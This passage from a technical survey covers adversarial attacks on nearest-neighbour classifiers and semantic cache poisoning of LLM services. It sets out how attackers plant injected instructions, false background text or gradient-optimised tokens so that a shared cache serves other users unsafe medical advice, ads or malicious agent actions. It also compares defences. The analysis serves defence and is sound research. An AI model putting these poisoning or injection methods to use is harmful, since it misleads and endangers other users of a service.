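Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, and η_λ is roughly how close a stored image must be to get a vote at that layer. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so each term is near 0 when the stored image is close enough to vote and near 1 when it is too far away. The attacker can follow the slope of this smooth function step by step, which isn't possible with a real vote because it switches abruptly.

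They rebuilt Deep k-Nearest Neighbors for MNIST and compared their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's:

| Attack | Accuracy | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's, up to 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's, up to 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's, total length about 3.4 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's, total length about 3.4 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

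The credibility figures in the attack rows cover only the images that fooled the classifier. The new attack reduced accuracy to zero with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

The disagreement that Papernot and McDaniel predicted did appear. In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, the altered 6 still had mostly 6s around it at the first layer, but its neighbours at later layers included enough 5s to outvote them. Some changes limited by total length made the digit ambiguous, for instance by fading the stroke that separates a 6 from a 5. But changes limited per pixel usually spread over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning, which is evidence against the explanation that successful attacks must redraw the digit.

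Plain k-NN on raw pixels seemed to do far better than the layered method, with 85.14% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2. That figure is probably too high. Using an exact calculation, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that changes half that size cut the accuracy of 1-NN on MNIST to about 73%. Sitawarin and Wagner's k-NN used more neighbours, which may explain some of the gap, but a more likely cause is that the attack on plain k-NN was weak.

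No exact calculation is available once a network computes the distance. The points equally close to two stored entries still form a flat boundary in embedding space, but the corresponding boundary among the original images can curve and fold, depending on the network. The quadratic programmes from the previous section therefore no longer apply, which leaves only attacks that may miss the smallest successful change.

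In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), Sitawarin and Wagner compared the changes such an attack finds with the smallest change that works, in a case where that minimum is known. They improved their 2019 attack by updating the chosen stored images during the search, pushing the input away from its own class as well as towards another, and starting some searches from images of the wrong class. For 1-NN telling 3s from 5s on raw pixels, the improved attack needed an average change of 2.75, compared with an exact minimum of 2.48. The 2019 attack needed 3.43, so a defence tested with it would have looked almost 40% stronger than it was.

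They then used the improved attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a version that looks only at the next-to-last layer, and a defence by Dubey and colleagues that combines the layers into one shorter list of numbers. None appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network under this attack, although all three had looked more robust under weaker ones.

### Can the system reject inputs that are far from everything stored?

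A plain k-NN classifier labels every input, however unusual. An operator can add a test that rejects inputs whose nearest stored examples are too far away. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a common version, which averages the distances from the input's embedding to its k closest stored embeddings and flags the input if the average is large.

This works reasonably well on unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed to fool it. Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score counts labels instead of measuring distance, but it serves the same purpose. When they showed their digit classifier pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's own confidence averaged 33%. For photographs of animals and objects shown to the house-number classifier, the averages were 15% and 52%. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small alterations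 tend to change detection scores less when the input is familiar. Its method therefore searches for the lowest score near each input, and the paper recommends starting from a network trained to resist attacks.

A rejection test can also enlarge the certified radius a little. Suppose a 1-NN system rejects any query whose nearest entry is more than a distance t away. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must bring the embedding within t of an entry with another label. That entry starts at least b away, so the embedding must move by at least b − t. In our example, with t = 0.45, it must move by 0.15 instead of 0.1, and the safe input radius rises from 0.002 to 0.003. But t can't be less than a, or the system would reject the original query, so the test can at most double the radius given by (b − a)/(2L).

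The main weakness is that changing the answer often also helps the input pass the test. To change a nearest-neighbour answer, the attacker moves the input's embedding towards stored examples of a wrong class. This also shortens the distance to the nearest examples, so the altered input may look more familiar than the original. When the attack limited only the total length of the change, as in the last row of the table above, the average credibility of successful attacks reached 0.38, although Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't designed their attack to raise it.

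Sitawarin and Wagner also measured the effect of rejecting images with low credibility. Rejecting everything below 0.1 reduced accuracy on ordinary MNIST images from 98.83% to 91.15%. Of the altered images that had fooled the classifier, 28% still passed when each pixel could change by up to 0.2, and 43% when the limit was 0.3. Because credibility is a ranking against held-out images, a threshold of 0.1 should reject no more than about a tenth of new images from the same source. There is no comparable limit on how many altered images pass, because the attacker chooses them. They nevertheless considered credibility a better warning sign than the network's ordinary confidence.

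Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested what happens when an attacker targets the distance directly. Unusually, his attack changes an image until people can no longer recognise it, while the network still gives it the original label. Tests based on the network's confidence flagged none of these images. A test based on distance in the network's feature space flagged all of them, until the attacker took that distance into account and evaded the test with no loss of success. The test measured distance to statistics fitted for each class, not to individual stored examples, so the result bears on neighbour distance only indirectly. But an attacker who can see the store can follow the slope of either distance in much the same way.

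Combining several layers doesn't necessarily solve this. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) argues that a detector of this kind remains breakable because it averages each layer's output into a much shorter list, which discards information. An attacker can also get a legitimate input rejected. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a very small change to a picture of a crab moved its score from the middle of the range for familiar images to the high end of the range for unfamiliar ones. A content filter might just send a falsely rejected picture to a human reviewer, but in a system that has to answer everyone, an attacker can use false rejections to deny service.

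Distance is therefore a sensible test for unfamiliar inputs but a poor one for attacks by someone who knows the test is in use. An attacker without access to the network or the store would find the gradient harder to follow, though we can't infer how much harder from white-box results.

### Training the network to stretch less

If the embedding is the weakness, the natural remedy is to make it more robust. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) argued for running k-NN on the features of a robustly trained network. Such a network can't change its output abruptly, so it struggles to separate similar images from different classes. k-NN might recover some of the accuracy lost this way.

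Recent evidence for this approach is limited. Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test, using small image networks and storing only one learned example, or prototype, per class. During training, they added random noise to each image and penalised the network whenever the embedding moved by more than 0.032 times the size of the noise.

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the combined system kept about 53% accuracy, while every version without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The gains were smaller on colour images. On CIFAR-10, an attack that minimises the total change needed an average change of 0.194 with or without the penalty, although the penalty helped against per-pixel attacks. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, the penalty reduced the prototype classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.4% to 67.2%.

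These networks don't have a certified radius, because the penalty discourages stretching without preventing it. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, about two and a half times the target. Making the penalty ten times heavier reduced violations to 40% but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.5% to 67.0%.

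The worst-case stretch could be large even if the average were low. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and random noise spreads its effect over all of them. A network that stretched one direction by a factor of 50 and ignored all the others would have an average stretch of only about 0.7 under such noise. An attacker would search for that one direction, which random noise would almost never point in.

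Such tests can easily mislead. Khan and colleagues report that in early experiments they mistakenly left the training penalty in the objective that the attack was meant to increase. This diverted the attack from changing the answer, so the network appeared much more robust than it was.

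## How can an attacker make a shared cache serve the wrong answer?

In a shared semantic cache, an attacker can plant an entry that other people's questions will match. One possible target, from Wu, Wang and colleagues, is a parent's question about giving a child aspirin. Suppose a health chatbot uses one cache for all its users. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker sends a message that resembles the parent's question but also contains text steering the model towards a wrong answer, that a low dose is safe.
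2. The cache finds no close match and passes the message to the language model, which gives the wrong answer.
3. The cache stores the message with the answer, as it does after every miss.
4. A parent asks the plain question. Its embedding is close enough to that of the attacker's message, so the cache returns the wrong answer.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *LaCache* and note that aspirin is unsafe for a child under 16 without a prescription because it is associated with Reye's syndrome.

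The attacker never edits the store, and the cache works as its designers intended. The parent sees only the answer, not the odd message stored with it. An exact-match cache would prevent this, because the attacker would have to send the same message as the parent, and the model would answer both the same way. As Wu, Wang and colleagues point out, services often tolerate users who trick a chatbot into giving them a bad answer, since the harm stays within one session. A shared cache can pass that answer on to other users.

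The attack fails if the model doesn't give the answer the attacker wants, or if the stored message doesn't match the later question. Liang and colleagues therefore calculate overall success as the share of messages that produce the intended answer, multiplied by the share of those that later match. If each share is 90%, the attack works 81% of the time. The two requirements conflict because text that changes the answer also tends to move the message's embedding away from that of the target question.

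*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simpler attack that avoids this conflict. If the model gets some wording of a question wrong, the attacker can ask it that way and let the cache store the mistake. This works only for mistakes the model already makes, so an attacker who wants to plant a chosen answer has to add something to the message.

### Keeping the target question

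Wu, Wang and colleagues call their attack semantic cache poisoning. The attacker's message has one part that makes it match the target question and another that changes the answer. In the black-box version, the matching part is the target question, word for word, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The other part can be an instruction to write about something, a false background passage for the model to rely on, or an order to ignore the question and print a set answer. Because the attacker writes the whole message, ordinary instructions are often enough to change the answer.

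In the white-box version, the attacker can run the cache's models and adjust the matching part, T. GPTCache checks similarity twice, so the attacker looks for the T that maximises a weighted sum of both scores:

λ·s_emb + (1 − λ)·s_text, subject to s_text ≥ τ

Here s_emb is the similarity of the embeddings, s_text is the second model's score, and τ is the threshold s_text must reach. Wu, Wang and colleagues give both scores equal weight. Their search starts with the target question and repeatedly replaces a random token (a word or part of a word) with the one estimated from the gradient to raise the score most. After 200 steps, it keeps the best version that passes the threshold. This raised the average similarity to the target from 0.87 to 0.94.

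They made 500 attempts in each setting. Each attempt used a random target question and a cache already holding 1,000 other questions. A language model judged whether the final answer matched the intended wrong one, and it agreed with human checkers in 148 of 150 cases.

| What changed the answer | AWS | Alibaba | Azure | GPTCache, black-box | GPTCache, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 79% | 92% | 85% | 84% | 86% |
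| False background | 76% | 77% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| Order to disregard the question | 87% | 93% | 91% | 94% | 98% |

The paper summarises these results as success rates of 88% on GPTCache, 82% on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba, although its AWS column averages 81%. The GPTCache figure combines both versions of the attack, while the cloud figures are for black-box attacks only. A text-to-image version, in which the attacker's addition put a sportswear logo into other users' pictures, succeeded 81% of the time.

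The researchers used similarity thresholds of 0.8 for Azure and 0.75 for AWS, which they describe as the defaults. Alibaba specifies no threshold, so they chose 0.8. They also applied Alibaba's ten-second expiry to AWS and Azure, which recommend a limit but don't set one. The researchers had deployed all the applications whose caches they attacked, so no outside users received the planted answers. A real attack of this kind would reach the users of one application, not everyone on the cloud service. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper went to press.

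These success rates assume that the victim asks exactly the target question. Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions. In the black-box version, 95.7% of the rewordings returned the planted answer, compared with 70.0% in the white-box version. They explain that the white-box text is optimised so closely for the exact target question that it matches fewer variations. An attacker who doesn't know how people will phrase a question may therefore do better with the simpler black-box version.

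Wu, Ying and colleagues tested the attack on more realistic wording. For the victims' messages, they used 100 requests to cancel a subscription from a customer-support dataset. The attacker had a language model write many versions of the request, then added text promoting a competitor. With GPTCache's default threshold of 0.8, an average of 66% of the victims' messages matched a planted entry. The highest rate was 72%, with more than 500 planted entries. Generating 500 of the attacker's messages cost about $0.75.

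The attack needed fewer planted entries when the application retrieved documents before consulting the cache. The cache then compared each question together with its documents, and because similar questions often brought up the same documents, the average similarity rose from about 0.77 to 0.83. The attacker got a comparable result with only 100 planted entries, although this test also used a lower threshold, 0.6. Of the answers returned on a hit, 92% contained the attacker's message, a lower share than without retrieval, probably because accurate documents corrected some of the answers before the cache stored them.

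### Starting from unrelated text

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, start from the other end. Their attack, CacheAttack, begins with a harmful request that has nothing to do with the victim's question, and searches for extra text that moves its embedding close to the victim's. If p is the harmful request, v the victim's question and s the added text, the search minimises

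1 − sim(g(p + s), g(v)) + λ·PPL(p + s)

where g is the embedding model. The first part of the formula is small when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. PPL is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and including it discourages obvious gibberish that a filter might catch. The weight λ sets how much natural wording matters compared with similarity.

The search uses gradients to suggest which token to replace, tries the replacements and keeps the best. Because the added text could interfere with the harmful request, the researchers opened it with wording chosen so that the language model would ignore the rest of the addition. The embedding model still takes the added text into account. The attack depends on this difference, which lets the added text determine the match while having little effect on the answer.

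CacheAttack also works on caches that store a model's intermediate calculations instead of its finished answers. In the version tested, the cache draws random planes through the embedding space and records which side of each plane a question's embedding is on. Two questions match if their embeddings are on the same side of every plane. The record changes abruptly when an embedding crosses a plane, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues smooth each change, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with votes, to give the attacker a gradient to follow.

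The attacker is assumed not to know the target's embedding model, so they run the search on a public model on their own computer. They then have to test whether the result works on the real cache. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack, they can do this easily by asking the target question and reading the reply. CacheAttack can use response time instead, because a cache hit skips the slow language model.

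Network delays make it harder to tell cache hits from misses by response time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore fit one bell curve to the logarithm of the response times for hits and another for misses. They collect sample hits by repeating questions, and sample misses by adding a random string to each question. They then classify a new response as a hit if its time is more likely under the hit curve than under the miss curve.

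If the victim's question misses the cache, the model answers it correctly and the cache stores that answer. This interferes with the next attempt, so the attacker has to wait for the entry to expire. A hundred failed attempts would mean about 17 minutes of waiting with a ten-second expiry, but more than three months with a one-day expiry. CacheAttack-1 tests every candidate on the real cache, so it has to wait each time. CacheAttack-2 tests candidates on the stand-in first and sends only those that work to the real cache.

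On GPTCache with a cosine threshold of 0.8, CacheAttack-1 got 86.9% of the victims' questions to match a planted entry, and CacheAttack-2 got 83.1%. A genetic algorithm, which improves the text by trial and error without gradients, got 36.2%. The returned answer contained the harmful content in 81.1% of cases for CacheAttack-1 and 77.1% for CacheAttack-2. The language model sometimes refused the harmful request, and the cache then stored the refusal. The hit rate stayed between 81.0% and 84.6% across five language models, because the match depends on the embeddings.

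These results come from only 50 victim questions, so the four-point gap between the two versions could easily be chance. On cloud services, CacheAttack-1 and CacheAttack-2 had hit rates of 80.6% and 78.2% on AWS, and 88.3% and 86.7% on Azure. The paper doesn't report the share of harmful answers, the thresholds or the embedding models for these services.

### How much does the stand-in matter?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also measured how well text optimised on one embedding model works on another. They used four small public models, with these hit rates:

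| Target model | Stand-in: MiniLM | Stand-in: GTE | Stand-in: E5 | Stand-in: BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

The attack nearly always works when the attacker's stand-in model is the same as the target model. MiniLM and GTE are also good substitutes for each other, as are E5 and BGE. With any other combination, the attack succeeds only 50% to 60% of the time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better between models with similar designs and training.

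The headline figure of 86.9% comes from using BGE as the stand-in for E5, the most favourable mismatched pair in the table. The average across all twelve mismatched pairs is 64%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect when choosing a stand-in at random from these four models. Even a 50% hit rate would be serious for a public service, because the attacker could optimise several messages on different stand-ins and keep whichever worked.

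The result on Azure is higher than for any mismatched pair, which is surprising for a model the attacker doesn't have. This may be because Azure's embeddings place most texts close together. Wu, Wang and colleagues found average similarities between their messages and the targets of 0.89 to 0.94 on Azure and 0.78 to 0.90 on AWS. If both teams used the same embedding models, a given threshold would be easier to reach on Azure. The black-box form of semantic cache poisoning needs no stand-in model, because a message containing the target question should be similar to it under almost any embedding model.

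### When the stored answer is an action

Language models that work as agents use tools such as databases, search engines or payment systems. Some cache their tool calls, so a wrong match can lead to the wrong action. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this with tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. For each task, they tried to make the cache return the result of a command that lists the server's user accounts.

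The attack produced a cache match in 90.6% of cases. The share of tasks in which the agent chose the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and the share with the right answer fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. The 8.7% must be the share of runs that still chose the right tool, although the paper defines it as the share that chose the attacker's tool, which would make the attack a failure. The cache missed in the other 9.4% of cases, and if the agent chose the right tool in 93.2% of those, it would do so in about 8.8% of all cases. All the tasks used the same malicious command, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work with others.

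A case study with a financial agent shows how this could cost someone money. The attacker asked the agent about a stock in a way that led it to place an order to sell 5,000 shares, and GPTCache stored the response along with the order. When a second user asked about market news, the question matched the planted entry, and the agent sold shares from that user's account. Without the attack, the agent answered the second user cautiously and made no trade.

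The case study is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. The attack also depended on a dangerous design choice, which was to let the agent carry out a stored order for a different person without calling a model or asking the account holder. An agent that cached only text would have given the user bad advice without changing the account.

### Are collisions inherent?

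Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that semantic caches are inherently vulnerable because they work like fuzzy hashes. An ordinary hash function turns any input into a short key of fixed length. There are more possible inputs than keys, so some inputs must share a key. Cryptographic hash functions are safe in practice because nobody can find two inputs that do. One reason is the avalanche effect, which means that changing one bit of the input should flip about half the bits of the key. An attacker whose input is one bit away from a collision therefore gets no hint of being close.

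A semantic cache needs the opposite property, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues call locality. A small change of wording should produce nearly the same key, or the cache would never match a reworded question. But locality also lets an attacker see whether each change has brought the embedding closer to the target. CacheAttack's search relies on this information, so locality is a good explanation of why collisions take little computation to find.

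It doesn't prove that harmful collisions are unavoidable, because locality only requires questions with the same answer to match. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CacheAttack, describe an ideal cache in which each entry matches all the questions its answer fits and no others. Such a cache would recognise every rewording without harmful collisions.

Real caches fall short of this because similar embeddings don't guarantee that the same answer is right. If a question that needs a different answer is at least as close to a cached entry as one that needs the same answer, any threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. Embeddings can also lose the details that distinguish the two questions, and no method that uses only the embeddings can recover them. How much they lose has to be measured. In one of Zhang, Yao and colleagues' tests, a classifier that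 used only the two embeddings caught 61.5% of the planted entries when set to reject about 5% of valid hits, so the embeddings still contained much of the useful information.

A better hash or index wouldn't fix this, because in both attacks the attacker's embedding is near the victim's. Liang and colleagues describe the requirement that a locality-sensitive hash should be likely to give nearby embeddings the same key, so a hash that meets it will tend to match the two.

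Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lemma about false hits. If h is the hit rate, the share of hits that are false is at least

1 − Pr[a cached answer would be right]/h

The proof uses counting. Suppose a cached answer would be right for 300 of 1,000 questions, and the cache returns a cached answer for 400 of them. At most 300 of those hits can be right, so at least 100 of the 400, or 25%, are false. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25.

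If a cached answer would be right for 600 of the questions instead, the formula gives −0.5, which doesn't tell us how many hits are false. All 400 hits could be right, or all could be false if the cache answered exactly the 400 questions for which it had no right answer. The lemma is useful only when the cache answers more questions than it has right answers for.

The lemma does not depend on locality or embeddings. It would also hold for a cache that matched questions at random, or for an exact-match cache full of outdated answers. For a planted answer that is wrong for everyone, it implies that every hit on that entry is false, which is true by definition. It doesn't show how easily an attacker can create the entry or how many people will match it. The case for an inherent weakness therefore rests on the fuzzy-hash argument and the experiments. They support the narrower conclusion that,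 with current embedding models, a threshold loose enough to be useful allows collisions that an attacker can find.

### What limits the attack?

Raising the threshold makes planting harder, but how much harder varies between studies. Wu, Ying and colleagues saw their hit rate drop sharply once the threshold rose above 0.75. CacheAttack's success declined gradually between 0.75 and 0.90. Wu, Wang and colleagues reported almost no effect until 0.95. The victims' wording probably explains much of the difference. The message planted by Wu, Wang and colleagues contained the victim's exact question, while the victims in Wu, Ying and colleagues' study wrote their own questions.

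The 0.95 figure is still hard to reconcile with Wu, Wang and colleagues' other results. Their black-box messages had an average similarity of only about 0.87 to their targets, which suggests that many would fail at a threshold of 0.9. They also say that white-box access matters more at such strict thresholds.

Competing entries are probably a bigger obstacle for popular questions. If the cache already holds a similar question, the attacker's message may match that entry, and the cache then stores nothing new. Even after the attacker plants an entry, the cache can return a different one that is closer to the victim's question. In one failed attempt, the target question was about a flying reptile, but a stored question about a bird named after the apostle Peter was a closer match than the planted entry, so the victim got an unrelated answer instead of the attacker's.

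When Wu, Wang and colleagues filled the cache with questions more similar to the target, the attack succeeded less often, especially beyond an average similarity of 0.8. Increasing the number of stored questions from none to 5,000 made little difference. In their main tests, they drew the stored questions at random from large question sets, so the cache rarely contained the target already. The attack may therefore succeed less often than the reported 82% to 89% when the target is a common question that someone else has just asked.

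An attacker can try to push competing entries out by sending many unrelated questions. If the cache removes its oldest entries first, about 1,000 new entries will clear a 1,000-entry cache, and other users' questions will supply some of them. This is harder with GPTCache's default policy of removing the least recently used entry, because each request for the popular question makes its correct answer recent again. Wu, Ying and colleagues describe the same difficulty for frequently used entries. But GPTCache's policy also protects a planted entry once it is in place.

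Expiry limits how long one planted entry lasts, but replacing it is cheap. With a ten-second expiry, Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would send about 8,600 messages a day, for a total of roughly $0.90. When the cache was limited by size instead of time, the attacker in their simulations needed less than one message a minute. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 1,400 users each ask 40 questions every three hours, the cache receives about five questions a second, and even if every question misses, a cache of 500 entries takes over a minute and a half to replace them all.

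The cost estimate leaves out the risk that another user's question blocks the attack. When use doesn't extend an entry's life, the attacker has to wait for the planted entry to expire and then resend the message. If another user asks the question first, the cache stores a correct answer, which can block the attacker until that answer expires too. A popular question therefore offers more victims but also makes it more likely that someone else asks first. Wu, Wang and colleagues accept that heavy traffic may make the attack intermittent, but argue that even occasional success can mislead many people over time.

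The attack is also harder if the message has to look like an ordinary question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues repeated both attacks on a cache with no defence, using about 800 planted messages for each. CacheAttack's method succeeded 91.6% of the time and semantic cache poisoning succeeded 80.2% of the time. They also tested a new version that worked the misleading part into the wording and kept each message fluent and about as long as a normal question. It succeeded only 30.0% of the time.

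## Which cache defences work against an attacker who knows them?

An attacker can get past a defence that inspects the planted message by rewriting the message until it passes. The attacker has much less control over a secret setting in the cache, or over the answer the language model would give to someone else's question. Defences that rely on these should therefore work better against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

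Any defence will also reject some legitimate cache hits. Each false alarm adds only one model call, but together they reduce the savings from caching, so evaluating a defence requires measuring both the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of legitimate hits that it still accepts.

### Screening the planted message

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest measuring a message's perplexity just before the cache stores it, and not storing it if the score is too high. This timing is sensible because the screening adds no delay to later hits, and an honest user with an oddly worded question still gets an answer. They compared the perplexity of planted messages with that of ordinary questions, but didn't report how many attacks a threshold would stop.

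Wu, Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against their own black-box attack. The filter caught every planted message but raised about three and a half false alarms for each one. The planted messages are ordinary sentences, so a threshold strict enough to catch them also flags normal questions.

They also tested three public classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. They counted a message as caught if at least two classifiers flagged it. Another defence used a language model to reword each message so that it might no longer match the target question. Each defence caught 95% of the messages that ordered the model to disregard the question. Against direct instructions, the classifiers caught 34% and rewording caught 6%. Against false background passages, the classifiers caught none and rewording caught 34%. An attacker who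 knew about the classifiers could therefore switch to a false background passage.

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge instead. Wu, Ying and colleagues had a small model review each hit for misleading content before the cache returned the answer. This cut the average share of victims' questions that hit a planted entry from 66% to 27%. They estimate that the review delays the first word of the answer by 0.2 to 3 seconds. The attacker in this test hadn't prepared for a judge, but one who had could try to influence it with text in the planted message.

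*Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems* (Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby, 2026) addresses malicious queries that trigger wrong hits through small changes of wording. Liang and colleagues describe the paper's defence as clustering-based isolation, which rejects malicious hits at lookup. If the clusters depend on the same embeddings as the cache, the planted message and the victim's question will tend to fall in the same cluster, because the attacker has already moved the message close to the question. Liang and colleagues didn't include clustering in their own comparison of defences.

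### Comparing the stored answer with the new question

Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that these filters fail because each checks one message in isolation. For example, a request to introduce Mount Fuji and its answer are both harmless, and the problem appears only when the cache returns that answer to someone who asked for the highest mountain in the world.

Their own defence therefore runs after the lookup. It uses a language model to measure how improbable the stored answer is as a reply to the new question, and rejects the hit if it is too improbable. In their tests it caught 81% to 100% of attacks, depending on the type. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. On the black-box attacks, the average F1 score was 0.37 for the perplexity filter, 0.53 for rewording and 0.50 for the classifiers.

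Many of the test questions had one correct answer, so a wrong answer stood out. Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weaker on matters of opinion. If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, an answer that recommends an obscure brand reads naturally. An attacker who wants to advertise a product would choose such questions anyway.

### Changing the key

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested a secret salt, a random string of five tokens that the cache adds to the start of every message before computing its embedding. The attacker doesn't know the string, so they can't reproduce the cache's embeddings exactly on their own computer. The best version reduced CacheAttack's hit rate by 21.0 percentage points, while adding the salt after the message reduced it by only 9.5 points. The attack still worked on most questions, because its hit rate without a salt was more than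 80%.

The salt has a limited effect because the cache adds it to both messages. Two similar embeddings usually stay similar when the same five tokens are added to both texts. If a salt changed the embeddings enough to break planted matches reliably, it might break legitimate matches too, and the study doesn't report how many of those survived. An attacker who knew about the salt could also add random strings during the search and keep only text that worked with most of them. A salt is even less of a threat to the black-box form of semantic cache poisoning, because that attack needs no stand-in model.

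A better embedding model also makes planted entries less effective. Wu, Ying and colleagues compared three OpenAI models and found that text-embedding-3-large matched fewer planted entries than the two cheaper models, particularly when the attacker had planted only a few. The large model costs 6.5 times as much as text-embedding-3-small.

### Giving each user a separate cache

Keeping a separate cache for each user stops cross-user attacks, even if the attacker knows about the defence. Each entry is labelled with a user's identifier, and the cache accepts a match only if that identifier is the same as the requester's. To reach a victim, the attacker would have to make the cache accept a false identifier, which is an ordinary account security problem.

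Giving each user a separate cache can lose much of the savings. If 500 people each ask the same question once, a shared cache calls the model once, while separate caches call it 500 times and store 500 copies of nearly the same entry. As a compromise, an operator could give each company its own cache. This would keep outsiders away, but colleagues could still plant entries for one another.

### Generating the start of a fresh answer

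LaCache, the defence that Liang and colleagues developed, keeps the cache shared and checks the stored answer against the beginning of a new one. It works as follows:

1. A new question arrives, and the cache looks for a stored question with a similar enough embedding. In the main tests the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.80.
2. If there is a match, the language model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new question.
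3. The cache computes an embedding of these tokens and compares it with the embedding of the stored answer's first 20 tokens.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.70, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh answer, and the cache stores it.

In the aspirin example, the parent's question and the planted message have a similarity of 0.825, so they match at the first step. The beginnings of the planted and fresh answers have a similarity of only 0.611, so the parent gets the fresh answer.

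The parent sends the question, so the attacker can't change how the model replies to it. To get past the defence, the attacker would have to make the planted answer begin like a genuine one, which conflicts with their aim of giving a different answer.

Liang and colleagues compared LaCache with three other defences. They strengthened each form of semantic cache poisoning by adding 20 tokens chosen to bring the message's embedding closer to the target's. The table shows how often planted entries matched the victim's question and passed the defence, counting only messages that had produced the intended answer. The last column shows how many of 500 reworded honest questions still hit the cache.

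| Defence | CacheAttack | Direct instruction | Order to disregard the question | False background | Honest hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 65% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| Question-and-answer perplexity | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% | 95% |
| Language-model judge | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

LaCache let through the fewest attacks in every column, but it also lost 7% of honest hits. These results come from LaCache's own developers, so an independent test would be valuable. The judge did nearly as well against CacheAttack, whose messages contain a request unrelated to the victim's question, but it missed most of the false background passages. These passages are also the hardest attacks for LaCache to detect, because a model that answers from a background passage tends to write in the style of a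 genuine answer. Only 112 of the 500 messages with a false background produced the intended answer in the first place, so the 14% is about 16 messages.

Wu, Wang and colleagues' check did much worse in Liang and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. Liang and colleagues blame the attacks' fluent wording, which the search had favoured. But Wu, Wang and colleagues describe a check that scores the victim's question and the stored answer. The attacker's added wording appears in neither, so it is hard to see how its fluency could affect the score. Liang and colleagues may have applied the check to the planted message instead, or set a different threshold, so their result is weak evidence against the original design.

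The undefended figures also depend on the 20 added tokens. Without them, the three forms of semantic cache poisoning matched only 9% to 17% of the time, even though each message contained the victim's full question. Wu, Wang and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for similar messages on other systems. Part of the difference is probably due to the embedding model. Liang and colleagues used BGE-large, which seems to separate a plain question from the same question with instructions attached. But BGE-large is public, so an attacker can run it and choose extra tokens that restore the match.

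### What does the theorem prove?

Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache catches an attack with high probability under two assumptions. Let y be the genuine answer and y* the planted one, with y_k and y*_k their first k tokens. Let d be the distance between two embeddings, and n the length of the shorter answer in tokens. The first assumption, semantic separability, is that the full answers differ substantially:

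d(y*, y) > δ/C

Here δ is the distance beyond which the cache seldom treats two texts as the same, and C is a constant between 0 and 1. The second assumption, prefix coherency, is that the beginnings of the answers retain much of this difference:

d(y*_k, y_k) > ε^(n−k) · d(y*, y)

The constant ε is also between 0 and 1, so each token beyond the first k can reduce the guaranteed difference a little. Together, the two mean that the beginnings are more than ε^(n−k) · δ/C apart. This is at least δ when ε^(n−k) is at least C, which holds if k is greater than n − ⌊log_ε C⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The check then catches the attack with a probability of at least 1 − p, where p is the highest chance that the cache treats two texts more than δ apart as the same.

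The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. In the main tests, δ was 0.30, and the cache rejected any answer whose beginning had a similarity below 0.70 (a distance above 0.30). The theorem therefore shows little more than that the check rejects beginnings that are far enough apart. Experiments are needed to show whether real attacks produce such beginnings.

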